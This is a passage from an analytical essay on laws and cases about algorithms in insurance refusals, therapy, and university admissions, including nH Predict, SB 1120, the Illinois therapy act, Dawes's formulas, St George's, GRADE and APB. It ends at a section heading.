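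In November 2023 patients and their families sued, alleging that UnitedHealth used the tool's estimates to decide how much care to cover, regardless of what the treating doctors recommended. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers sell as an alternative to traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

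UnitedHealthcare told a reporter in 2023 that the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and only helps to show what care a patient may need, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025). But Potter cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. Staff who had to meet that target would have had little freedom to disagree with the software, whoever signed the refusal.

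The lawsuit is best known for the claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed, and according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 refusals, patients would have appealed 20 and won 18. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate is probably lower than 90%, but nobody can calculate it from these numbers because they don't show how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong.

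Potter gives more useful figures for the whole Medicare Advantage market. Insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors challenged about 12% of those refusals, and more than 80% of the challenges succeeded. So even if every unchallenged refusal was right, nearly one refusal in ten was wrong or based on incomplete information. These figures cover refusals made with and without AI.

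A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cites this finding in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how many of the additional refusals were wrong or how many the software caused.

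### Where the lawsuits stand

Neither case has gone to trial. In February 2025 the judge in the UnitedHealth case dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) let two contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that its clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The remaining dispute is whether the company kept that promise, so a victory for the patients would not create a general right to a human decision.

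In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to represent all affected patients, and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. UnitedHealth has tried to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) objects that the company raised this defence far too late.

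A federal judge in California let some plaintiffs in the Cigna case pursue claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty, Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported. Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue those claims because Cigna had given evidence that PXDX never handled their cases and they had no evidence to the contrary, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Patients rarely know how an insurer reached its decision, so any rule about human review is hard for them to enforce.

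By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) names two remaining plaintiffs and proposes small changes to a schedule that had set the trial for November 2027. A similar lawsuit over PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

### The Medicare rule and SB 1120

Stricter federal rules for Medicare Advantage took effect in January 2024. A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must now review a request before the insurer refuses it as medically unnecessary. In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare issued a memo that the law firm Reed Smith describes as clarifying how the rule applies to algorithms.

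The CMS memo allows software to "assist" with coverage decisions, but the insurer remains responsible for following the rules, according to Heart Rhythm Society's *CMS Releases FAQs on Medicare Advantage Plan Use of Artificial Intelligence*. An algorithm violates those rules if it relies on a larger data set instead of the patient's own medical history, the doctor's recommendation or the clinical notes, according to AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans*. Under the memo, an insurer may use software to estimate how long a patient will need care, as nH Predict does, but may not end the care based on that estimate alone.

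Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), software may not "deny, delay, or modify health care services" for reasons based even partly on medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

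California had already reserved medical refusals for licensed professionals, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 1120 (Becker)* (2024), acknowledges. The bill's important additions were the list of what the reviewer must consider and the broad definition of the software. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that a system like PXDX is not an algorithm. A doctor who signs refusals in batches without opening a file would clearly break the law.

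But SB 1120 sets no minimum time for a review, and does not require the insurer to record which documents the reviewer opened. A doctor who glanced at each file for a minute could claim to have considered everything on the list. Insurers must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal, and this older requirement may do more to encourage care.

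Other states have since written the restriction in different ways:

| Rule | What it restricts | What it requires of a person | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule, 2024 | Refusals without expert review | Review by someone with relevant expertise | Federal audits, fines and limits on enrolment |
| California SB 1120, 2024 | Refusal, delay or modification by software, even in part | Consideration of the doctor's advice and the patient's history and circumstances | State inspections and fines; a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime |
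| Texas SB 815, 2025 | Refusals that software makes "wholly or partly" | A decision that the software has not made | State audits of the software |
| Arizona HB 2175, 2025 | Medical refusals, with or without software | Individual review by a medical director using independent judgement | State insurance regulator |

The Texas wording might cover software that scores a request before a doctor refuses it, depending on what counts as making a decision "partly". Arizona's law bars the doctor from relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. That seems the better response to Cigna's practice, where doctors not using their own judgement was a bigger problem than how sophisticated the software was. But it is harder to enforce, because a regulator can inspect a program more easily than it can check whether a doctor judged independently.

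### Why software may approve but not refuse

These laws generally leave insurers free to automate approvals. Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's reading of the Medicare memo, lists easier approvals among the potential benefits of AI. California's text is slightly less clear. One sentence of SB 1120 forbids software to refuse, delay or modify care, but the next requires a licensed professional to make every "determination of medical necessity", which read literally would include approvals. The older part of the same statute reserves only refusals and modifications for professionals, so it is more plausible that insurers may automate approvals.

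A wrong approval can harm a patient as well as waste money, so the usual reason for treating the two decisions differently, that only a wrong refusal can damage a patient's health, is too simple. Unnecessary surgery can injure a patient, and Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the development of PXDX, told ProPublica that its purpose was to stop care that was unneeded or even harmful. Mistaken approvals also cost employers money when they fund their own health plans and pay an insurer to run them. Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren and four other employers with such plans sued UnitedHealth in October 2026 for allegedly approving claims improperly (Emerson, 2026, *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*).

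A better reason is that a clinician has already examined the patient and asked for the treatment. Software that approves the request agrees with that clinician, while software that refuses it overrules the only person involved who has met the patient. The argument is weaker when clinicians earn more by providing more treatment, but insurers have the data and staff to find wrong approvals, and can audit doctors who order suspiciously many procedures. A patient facing a wrong refusal, by contrast, may be ill and know nothing about how the decision was made.

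An insurer that pays claims from its own funds also profits when it refuses. Requiring a licensed reviewer does not remove this conflict of interest, because the reviewer usually works for the insurer, but it does make refusals more expensive. If a $350 blood test needs a real review, the insurer may find it cheaper to pay the claim, which is what Muney said Cigna used to do with small claims. The requirement can therefore protect patients even if the reviewer never catches an error, as long as the review takes enough time to cost the insurer money.

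AutoPap and IDx-DR had almost the opposite arrangement, since they could give the more dangerous answer without human review. The FDA allowed this because of trial results, but insurers have published no comparable trials of their refusals. Good results from such trials would weaken the argument that software might wrongly refuse care, but not the objection to letting a company with a financial interest overrule a patient's doctor.

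Medicare adopted the same division in January 2026 for its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) programme. Traditional Medicare had required prior authorization for very few services. By Potter's figures, it handled fewer than 400,000 requests in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. WISeR adds reviews in six states for a short list of treatments, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Private companies use AI to review requests, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a request does not meet Medicare's requirements. Doctors can skip the advance request, but then face a review before Medicare pays.

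Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for the quality of their work, so they have a direct incentive to refuse requests. The clinician who is supposed to guard against bad refusals works for them. Medicare can audit their decisions, and doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. A random check by clinicians with no stake in the savings would be a stronger safeguard, especially if it included refusals nobody had challenged.

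### Illinois keeps AI out of the therapy session

Illinois passed its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. The Act prohibits anyone from offering or advertising therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A licensed therapist may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect their emotions or mental states. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

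Therapists can still use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling, billing and messages about appointments. They can also use it to keep records and therapy notes, analyse anonymised data about clients' progress, and find outside resources for a client. If a therapist uses AI for the second group of tasks and records or transcribes a session, the client must first receive a written explanation and agree. The therapist remains fully responsible for whatever the software produces.

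The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the Act and can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. Both companies and individuals are liable, which fills a gap in the powers of ordinary licensing boards.

The Act's stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. This is mainly an argument about error and accountability, and supporters of SB 1120 argued similarly. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, warned that wrongful refusals could lead to serious illness or death. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, pointed to data entry mistakes, outdated medical evidence and bias.

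Illinois bans software from holding therapeutic conversations even when a licensed therapist supervises it and accepts responsibility for it, so concerns about error and accountability don't fully explain the ban. It would apply even to a chatbot that a trial had shown to work as well as a therapist. Caution may be part of the reason, because a chatbot's mistake with a suicidal client could be fatal before any therapist had read the conversation. But the ban makes most sense if the relationship with another person is part of the treatment.

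Patients don't need a relationship with an insurer's medical director. Van Terheyden complained that his refusal came from someone with "no knowledge of me", and a careful reading of his file would have answered that complaint. The Medicare memo and SB 1120 both require attention to the individual patient, which resembles the individual justice that Binns defended. A reviewer who has never met the patient could satisfy that requirement in an hour, but the Illinois law requires the professional to be present throughout therapy.

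### Access to care and professional income

The strongest objection to the Illinois law is that many people can't find or afford a therapist, so the alternative to a chatbot may be no treatment. Some evidence suggests that chatbots can help. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot with 210 adults. Those who used it for four weeks had larger reductions in symptoms than those on a waiting list. The trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist. Researchers also monitored the conversations for safety, so the results support supervised use much more strongly than unsupervised use.

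Defenders of the Act can reply that it exempts peer support, religious counselling, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. A general-purpose chatbot that doesn't advertise therapy probably also falls outside it. But it is odd that a person in distress can still confide in a chatbot nobody has tested for that purpose, while a company with good trial results can't offer its product as therapy. In 2025, Utah chose disclosure and privacy rules for mental health chatbots instead of a ban. Illinois could keep its general rule and exempt systems that pass independent trials and have a clinician on call.

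The access objection is weaker for insurance, because a rule that restricts only refusals doesn't stop software from approving care immediately. Such a rule may raise premiums, since insurers will pay for more reviewers and more small claims. Muney told ProPublica that manual review of every PXDX refusal would mean hiring many more medical directors. Requests that software doesn't approve also have to wait for a person, although California generally requires insurers to decide within five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases.

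Critics can also point out that these laws benefit professions that supported them. The California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120, and doctors gain from review work and from having fewer bills refused. Social workers supported the Illinois law, which protects their profession from a cheap competitor. Insurers complained that an earlier draft of SB 1120 would have added cost for no benefit by requiring reviewers to share the treating provider's specialty. The final law requires only competence in the clinical issues, which makes it harder to dismiss as job protection. The Illinois law is more open to this criticism because it gives a competitor no way to qualify by performing well.

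### Federal law and the reach of the states

Federal law already limits the state insurance rules. As the judge in the UnitedHealth case explained, federal standards override state laws on Medicare Advantage plans, except those on licensing and solvency. SB 1120 therefore gives little help to patients like Gene Lokken, who must rely on the federal rule. Another federal law largely exempts health plans that employers fund themselves from state insurance regulation, and those plans cover most American workers with employer insurance.

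In 2025 the federal government began to challenge state AI laws more broadly. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. The order also called for a proposed federal law to override conflicting state rules. Its list of exemptions for that proposal included child safety, but not health insurance or psychotherapy.

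An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 1120 and the Illinois Act remain in force unless Congress or a court decides otherwise. The insurance laws look safer. A federal statute from 1945 protects state insurance regulation from Acts of Congress that don't specifically concern insurance, and the administration would find it awkward to attack a restriction that Medicare itself imposes through WISeR. The Illinois Act is a more likely target because it has no federal counterpart and keeps an entire type of product off the market.

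## Early formulas for selecting students: Oregon, St George's and Texas

American insurance and therapy laws specify what kind of person must decide, but universities have mostly settled that question for themselves. Between the 1970s and 2020, the psychology department at the University of Oregon, a London medical school and the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin each used a formula to help choose students. At Oregon, the psychologist Robyn Dawes checked the formula against how well students later did. The developers in London and Texas checked theirs against their own selectors' past decisions, so they counted any mistakes in those decisions as correct.

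### Dawes's comparison

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book about two ways of making a prediction from the same facts. An expert can weigh the facts mentally, which psychologists call clinical prediction, or a formula can combine them, which they call statistical or mechanical prediction. The studies Meehl reviewed favoured the formula. Dawes made the same comparison for his own department's admissions and published the results in 1971.

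The students had entered the department's graduate programme between 1964 and 1967. In spring 1969 the faculty rated 111 of them on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, defended this measure by arguing that professors' opinions largely determine what job a student gets afterwards. He tried to predict the ratings from three facts in each application: the undergraduate grade average, how selective the student's college was, and the score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standard test.

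A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. The facts first have to be on a common scale, or a test score in the hundreds would far outweigh a grade average that can't exceed 4. Dawes imagined one applicant with a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. Suppose the average applicant has 650 and 3.5, and the standard deviations, which measure the usual spread, are 100 points and 0.25. The first applicant is 1 standard deviation above average on the test and 0.8 below on grades, for a total of 0.2. The second is 0.3 above on the test and 0.8 above on grades, for a total of 1.1. With equal weights, the second applicant ranks higher, and the department would have to count the test more than twice as heavily as grades to reverse the order. Few professors could reliably do this arithmetic in their heads for hundreds of files.

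Dawes measured each method by its correlation with the later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19, although the committee had seen much more of each application. The linear model had a correlation of 0.38 when Dawes fitted its weights to one half of the students and tested them on the other, and 0.48 when he gave the three facts equal weight.

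The famous result for the committee is uncertain. The committee's rating scale had changed from year to year, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students for that comparison, and the true correlation could lie anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. The Oregon data alone can't establish that the formula was better, so the case for formulas depends on other studies finding the same thing.

### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

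Dawes also modeled how the committee usually decided, by fitting the weights to its ratings instead of to the students' later success. This model predicted that success slightly better than the committee did.

Suppose a professor marks applicants' grades and test scores out of 10 and believes the two matter equally. Applicant A has 8 and 7, which should total 15, but the professor reads the file late in the day after two brilliant ones and gives it 13. Applicant B has 7 and 7, which should total 14, but the file comes after a run of weak ones and gets 15. The professor therefore ranks B above A. Over several hundred files these errors roughly cancel out, so a model fitted to all the ratings recovers the professor's rule of adding the two marks. It gives A 15 and B 14, ranking them as the professor intended.

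If such lapses vary as much as the applicants' real totals, half the variation in the professor's ratings is noise. A rule that would correlate 0.40 with success then produces ratings that correlate only 0.28. The copy can still predict less well than the professor if the professor's departures from the rule contain real information. B may have got the extra mark for a letter describing original research, which is not among the model's inputs. Dawes added another condition for the copy to predict better, that the judge's deviations must not be systematically related to the facts under consideration. Alpha Architect, an investment research site, reproduces this passage of the 1971 paper.

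Dawes compared several kinds of formula in three studies of graduate students. In the two University of Illinois studies, other students predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students from ten facts about each.

| Source of the prediction | Later ratings at Oregon | Illinois grades, predicted by Illinois students | Illinois grades, predicted by Oregon students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judges | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
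| A model of the judges | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Random weights | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Weights fitted to outcomes, then tested on other students | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

For the random weights, Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan fixed only whether each fact counted for or against an applicant, so that better grades always helped, and set how much it counted at random. These models did at least as well as the models of the judges. Most of the gain from modelling the judges therefore came from adding up sensible facts in the same way every time, and little of it came from the judges' particular weights.

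People still had to choose the facts that went into a formula. Dawes described a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then fatal, in which expert doctors graded features of each biopsy and then judged its overall severity. The doctors noticed features that mattered but combined them poorly. Their overall judgement had virtually no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their grades did predict survival.

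Later reviews have supported Meehl. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl cited an analysis of 136 studies, of which no more than 5% went against the formula. For hiring and admissions, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, found that predictions were consistently and substantially less accurate when people combined the information themselves. According to the abstract, as printed by Decision Science News, formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) conclude a little more cautiously that formulas match or outperform human judgement, and add that practitioners seldom use them.

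Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, found some exceptions in medicine, where doctors who had examined the patients predicted better than formulas that used only part of what the doctors knew. These results support letting a person contribute information the formula lacks, but they don't show that the person should also do the final weighing, since a better formula could include that information.

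### Turning away applicants with a cut-off

Dawes found a more practical use for the formula. A cut-off score could have removed 55% of the applicants whom the Oregon committee had considered and rejected, without removing anyone it had accepted.

He tested this on the following year's applicants before the department adopted it. He told his colleagues that they would see only the applicants who had passed the screen, then secretly added any who had failed it but seemed to have a strength that grades and test scores had missed. Nobody noticed, and none of the added applicants got a high enough rating to have a chance of admission. For each of them, someone who had passed the screen had a comparable strength.

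The department later told potential applicants how the screen worked. They could add their average GRE score to 100 times their grade average, and if the total was below 950 (which Dawes and colleagues misprint as 9.50), the department advised them not to waste their time applying. An applicant with an average GRE score of 580 and a grade average of 3.5 would get 930 and could save the $25 fee. The department also published the chances of admission at scores above the cutoff.

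The professors still chose among applicants above the cut-off, but the formula was in effect an autonomous system for those below it, and it issued only refusals. This is the reverse of the arrangement in the American insurance laws. Unlike Dawes's first study, the secret test measured whether the screen agreed with the committee. It could not show whether the committee was right about people with low scores.

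### Nobody knows how the rejected would have done

The main objection to all these comparisons is that a university sees outcomes only for the students it admits, which also distorts the correlations. A committee usually admits someone with poor grades only when something else in the file is strong, so grades predict performance less well among admitted students than they would among all applicants. The distortion may well have lowered the Oregon committee's correlation more than the formula's, because the committee had used its ratings to decide who got in, leaving few students with low ratings to compare.

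Dawes acknowledged that such studies cover only accepted applicants. The Illinois results avoid part of the problem, since the judges there had not selected the students whose grades they were predicting, and a formula with equal weights still predicted those grades much better than they did. But those students had all been admitted. To learn whether a formula or a committee is wrongly rejecting people, a university would have to admit some applicants it expected to fail.

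All the correlations were low. A dean told Dawes that improving on the committee's 0.2 with the formula's 0.4 was no great achievement, because "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation in later ratings and the committee for 4%, and asked why anyone assumed that the remaining 84% was predictable. Much of a career depends on luck and events after admission. His reply is a good defence of the formula over the committee, but it also means that either method will turn away many people who would have done well.

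Other critics called the method dehumanising. At a fair in Los Angeles, Dawes overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department in California had rejected her on numbers alone, without an interview. "How can they possibly tell what I'm like?" she asked. He answered that they couldn't, and that an interview wouldn't have helped. A grade average records three and a half years of work judged by many professors, and he thought it conceited, and therefore unethical, to prefer an impression from a half-hour conversation. He was also wary of exceptions, because a committee that admits a low scorer for some special talent has to refuse a higher scorer whose talents it may never have looked for.

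Dawes's defence is persuasive if applicants mainly want the most accurate decision. It is less persuasive to someone who wants a hearing, and it can't satisfy Binns's idea of individual justice, because a formula judges each applicant by how earlier applicants performed. Oregon did at least tell applicants the rule in advance, which few committees could do. Dawes also assumed that the numbers used in the formula were fair to use.

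### St George's: a program built to agree with its staff

St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places. It interviewed roughly a quarter of the applicants and offered places to about 70% of those, so it rejected most applicants without meeting them. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do this first sorting, both to save work and to remove inconsistencies in how staff chose. According to Lowry and Macpherson's 1988 editorial in the British Medical Journal, *A Blot on the Profession*, Franglen studied how staff chose applicants and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a correlation of 90 to 95% with the selection panel's. By 1982 the computer was doing all the initial selection.

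The national application form didn't ask about race, so the school inferred it from an applicant's surname and place of birth. The program then marked down women and people it classed as non-Caucasian, whatever their academic record.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, had been asking the dean how the school selected students and had received no proper answer. In late 1986 he walked past an office where William Evans, a junior administrator, was entering applications. By Collier's account, he asked Evans to enter one applicant as a white man, and the program gave a score of 19, low enough for an interview. When he asked Evans to change the same applicant to a non-white woman, the score rose to 37, which meant rejection. Franglen then came in, and when Collier told him the program was illegal, Franglen replied, "It used to be worse." Evans had raised the problem internally in 1984, but his manager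 had told him to keep it confidential, partly so that Collier wouldn't hear of it.

Collier and another senior lecturer, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the body that enforced Britain's law against racial discrimination. The Commission published its findings on 25 February 1988. It found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination, and estimated that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year might have been denied an interview purely because of their race or sex. It also criticised the staff. Many did not know what the program contained, and those who did had failed to report it. The Commission could have served the school with a legal notice to stop discriminating, but chose not to.

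The school's intake helped hide the problem. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so St George's looked better than most rivals on the usual measure. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, explains that 37% of the non-Caucasian students had entered through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill empty places after exam results come out, compared with 11% of the Caucasian students. Many of them had got in on their grades after missing out in the main round. A check on who enrolled would have missed a bias at the interview stage, just as the total number of cancers found can hide the ones a machine wrongly cleared.

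### The machine or the record it copied

Lowry and Macpherson argued that the program added no new bias and merely reflected the bias already in the school's human decisions. The high correlation supports them, as does evidence from other schools. The Independent later reported research showing that applicants with non-European surnames were significantly less likely to win a place at 12 of 28 medical schools, even though discrimination had declined since 1986.

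But a high overall correlation can't show that the program treated each group exactly as the panel had. If a group makes up only a small share of applicants, a program could be noticeably harsher on its members and still correlate highly with the panel's decisions overall. Somebody also had to write the steps that turned a surname into a racial category and attached a penalty to it. Franglen's remark suggests that he knew about the penalty and had reduced it without removing it.

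The prejudice at St George's began with people, and the school made it worse by automating it. A model of a judge keeps the judge's consistent habits but not the passing moods, which is why Dawes's models did better than the people they copied. At St George's, one of the consistent habits was discrimination. With human selectors, a woman with a foreign name might have reached a fair-minded reader, or an unfair one on a good day. The program gave her the same penalty every time, and no reader saw her file to object.

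The program also made the prejudice much easier to prove. Collier changed an applicant's race and sex on a screen and saw the score change. He couldn't have tested a committee this way, because its members could always have attributed their decision to something else in the file.

The school accepted the findings, scrapped the program and revised its admissions procedures. By the time Lowry and Macpherson wrote, it had offered places to three applicants it had earlier rejected and was trying to contact people who might have suffered. The Commission recommended training for everyone involved in selection and said no one person should be solely responsible for any stage. It also wanted all staff who took part in selection with a computer program to find out what the program contained.

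Its most lasting proposal was to ask applicants about their race, so that universities could compare those who applied with those who got in. Restoring human selectors would not have been enough, because the program's penalties came from human selectors. A minister told Parliament that institutions were responsible for their own admissions, within the law, but that all of them should monitor their procedures (Hansard, 1988). The central admissions bodies began recording the race of home applicants in 1990.

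### GRADE: full review for the doubtful cases

By 2012 the computer science department at Texas was getting nearly three times as many doctoral applications as in the early 1990s. At least two professors read every file, taking 10 to 30 minutes each. Austin Waters, a graduate student, and Risto Miikkulainen, a professor, built a system called GRADE to reduce the work. They trained it on 1,467 applications from the previous four years to predict whether the committee would admit each new applicant (Waters and Miikkulainen 2013, *GRADE*). GRADE turned that prediction into a score from 0 to 5 and listed the strongest and weakest parts of the file.

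In GRADE's 2012 trial, committee members didn't see its scores. One professor read each file, and if the professor's review and GRADE's score both pointed to rejection, nobody read the file again. This cut the number of reviews by 24% while keeping the first human opinion independent. The Scottish simulation used a similar rule, in which software replaced the second mammogram reader only when it agreed with the first.

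In 2013 the department let the committee see the scores and used them to divide up 588 files:

| GRADE's score | Files | First human review |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4, likely to be admitted | 27 | Quick check |
| Between 3.83 and 4.4 | 148 | Full review |
| 3.83 or below, likely to be rejected | 413 | Quick check |

A check took about four minutes, roughly a fifth as long as a full review. The department told the checker to look for things GRADE couldn't read, such as publications, awards and the reputation of the people who had written recommendations. A professor who disagreed with the score had to do a full review. The committee then reviewed 103 files a second time, most of them borderline, and met to make the final decisions.

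After checking the 440 files at the top and bottom, reviewers gave 78 of them, more than one in six, a full reading. But GRADE's largest errors were among the files meant to get the least attention. It scored these applicants between 1 and 2, while professors scored them between 2 and 4, perhaps because its data left out some of their publications.

Waters and Miikkulainen estimated that the committee spent 145 hours on reviews, compared with 549 under the old process, a saving of 74%. Their estimate assumes that GRADE's notes made each full review about a quarter quicker. It also leaves out 150 full reviews that professors did when the chair had asked only for checks. At 20 minutes each, these would add 50 hours and reduce the saving to about 64%.

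The evidence on quality is much weaker. GRADE predicted 87.1% of the committee's decisions correctly, but a program that rejected everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time. GRADE was best at spotting clear rejections, and could identify about half of the rejected applicants while screening out almost none of those admitted. Dawes had found something close to this with two or three numbers some forty years earlier. In 2013, the committee saw GRADE's scores before deciding, so some of the agreement may have come from professors following the score. Waters and Miikkulainen did not report whether the students GRADE favoured went on to do better research.

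### Why Texas stopped

The department used GRADE for admissions from 2013 to 2019 and stopped in early 2020. It told the public only on 1 December 2020, in a tweet posted while Waters and Miikkulainen were giving an online talk about the system to physicists at the University of Maryland. Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in California, had criticised GRADE on Twitter the day before. In its tweet, the department said it had phased out GRADE because it knew such systems could encode bias, according to The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020). In a later statement, which Texas Standard printed in full, the university instead said that changes in data and software had made the system too hard to maintain. Both reasons may be true, but the public criticism can't have caused the decision, because it came months afterwards.

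GRADE did not use race or sex. Waters and Miikkulainen tried adding gender, ethnicity and national origin, found that the model gave them no weight, and concluded that the committee had judged applicants on academic merit. That conclusion is too strong, because a weight of zero means only that these attributes added nothing useful once the model had everything else in the file. The model also used the department's past record of admitting people from each university and its professors' list of "elite" and "good" institutions. If earlier committees had undervalued women's colleges or historically Black universities, as critics suggested to Inside Higher Ed (2020), GRADE would have given their graduates lower scores without using anyone's race or sex.

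Comparing scores and final decisions across groups would have been a better test. Manish Raghavan, who studied bias in algorithms at Cornell University, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that nobody seemed to have done this. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether GRADE treated applicants less fairly than the professors would have on their own, or whether dropping GRADE helped anyone.

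The university's main defence was that at least one faculty member had looked at every application. Steve Rolston, who chaired Maryland's physics department, found this unconvincing, because a reviewer who has been told that the algorithm rated someone poorly will see the file differently. The Texas department had avoided this problem in its 2012 trial by hiding the scores. It could have kept hiding them for the first reading, but it would have saved much less time.

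Oregon had given applicants its formula and their chances of admission. At Texas, few people had heard of GRADE before the tweet that announced its end. The Register asked the university whether it had told applicants that an algorithm was screening them, and the university declined to answer.

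## French university places: a regulator orders human intervention

Oregon, St George's and Texas used formulas meant to pick out promising applicants, but France used one that took no account of promise. In 2017 a national website called Admission Post-Bac (APB) ranked applicants for oversubscribed degrees by where they lived, how they had ordered their choices and whether they had a family. It drew lots among those still tied. That August the country's data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered the government to involve people in the process.

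### How APB ranked applicants

French law opened university degrees to everyone who had passed the baccalauréat, the school-leaving exam, and barred universities from selecting students for most of them. Other courses, such as the preparatory classes for elite colleges, could select their students. When a non-selective degree had too many applicants, the law required the state to allocate places according to where applicants lived, their family situation and their preferences.

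APB's matching program needed a ranked list of applicants from every course, but universities that weren't allowed to select had no such lists. According to *Admission post-bac et accès à l'enseignement supérieur* (2017), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit court, the ministry added a second program in 2009 to generate them. These lists determined who got in only when a degree had more applicants than places.

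Under the 2017 rules, the program first put applicants from the university's own education district ahead of all others. Within each group, it compared how high each person had placed the degree among their choices of non-selective degrees, and then among all their choices. Next came applicants who were married, living with a partner or supporting a dependant. If people were still tied, the program gave each a random number. Suppose six people apply for a psychology degree:

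| Applicant | District | Place among degree choices | Place among all choices | Partner or dependant | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inès | Same | 1st | 1st | Yes | 1 |
| Lucas | Same | 1st | 1st | No | 2 or 3, by lot |
| Manon | Same | 1st | 1st | No | 2 or 3, by lot |
| Hugo | Same | 1st | 3rd | No | 4 |
| Léa | Same | 2nd | 2nd | No | 5 |
| Karim | Other | 1st | 1st | No | 6 |

If the degree has two places, Inès gets one and a random number decides whether Lucas or Manon gets the other. Karim comes last however good his marks are. Hugo ranks below Lucas and Manon only because he listed two preparatory classes first. The ministry advised applicants to list their choices in order of preference, but anyone who did so and kept a popular degree as a backup could easily miss out on it.

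The rules had been further from the law before 2017. The Cour des comptes read the program's code for 2016 and found that it gave priority to pupils of French schools abroad, and to new students over those changing course, though the law mentioned neither priority. The ministry corrected the rules in April 2017, when that year's round was already under way.

The lottery affected fewer people than the public anger suggested. In 2015, about 113,600 final-year pupils ranked a degree in their own district first, and the program had to draw lots among 40,000 of them. It turned away 3,187, nearly half of whom had applied for sports science. Most got another of their choices, and about 700 got no place.

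The Cour des comptes thought APB's crude criteria easier to defend than the two practices they had replaced. In the Paris region, universities had enrolled an estimated 27% of students outside the official system, often as a favour. Elsewhere, some universities had admitted students first come, first served, which helped applicants who knew how the system worked.

### The CNIL's decision

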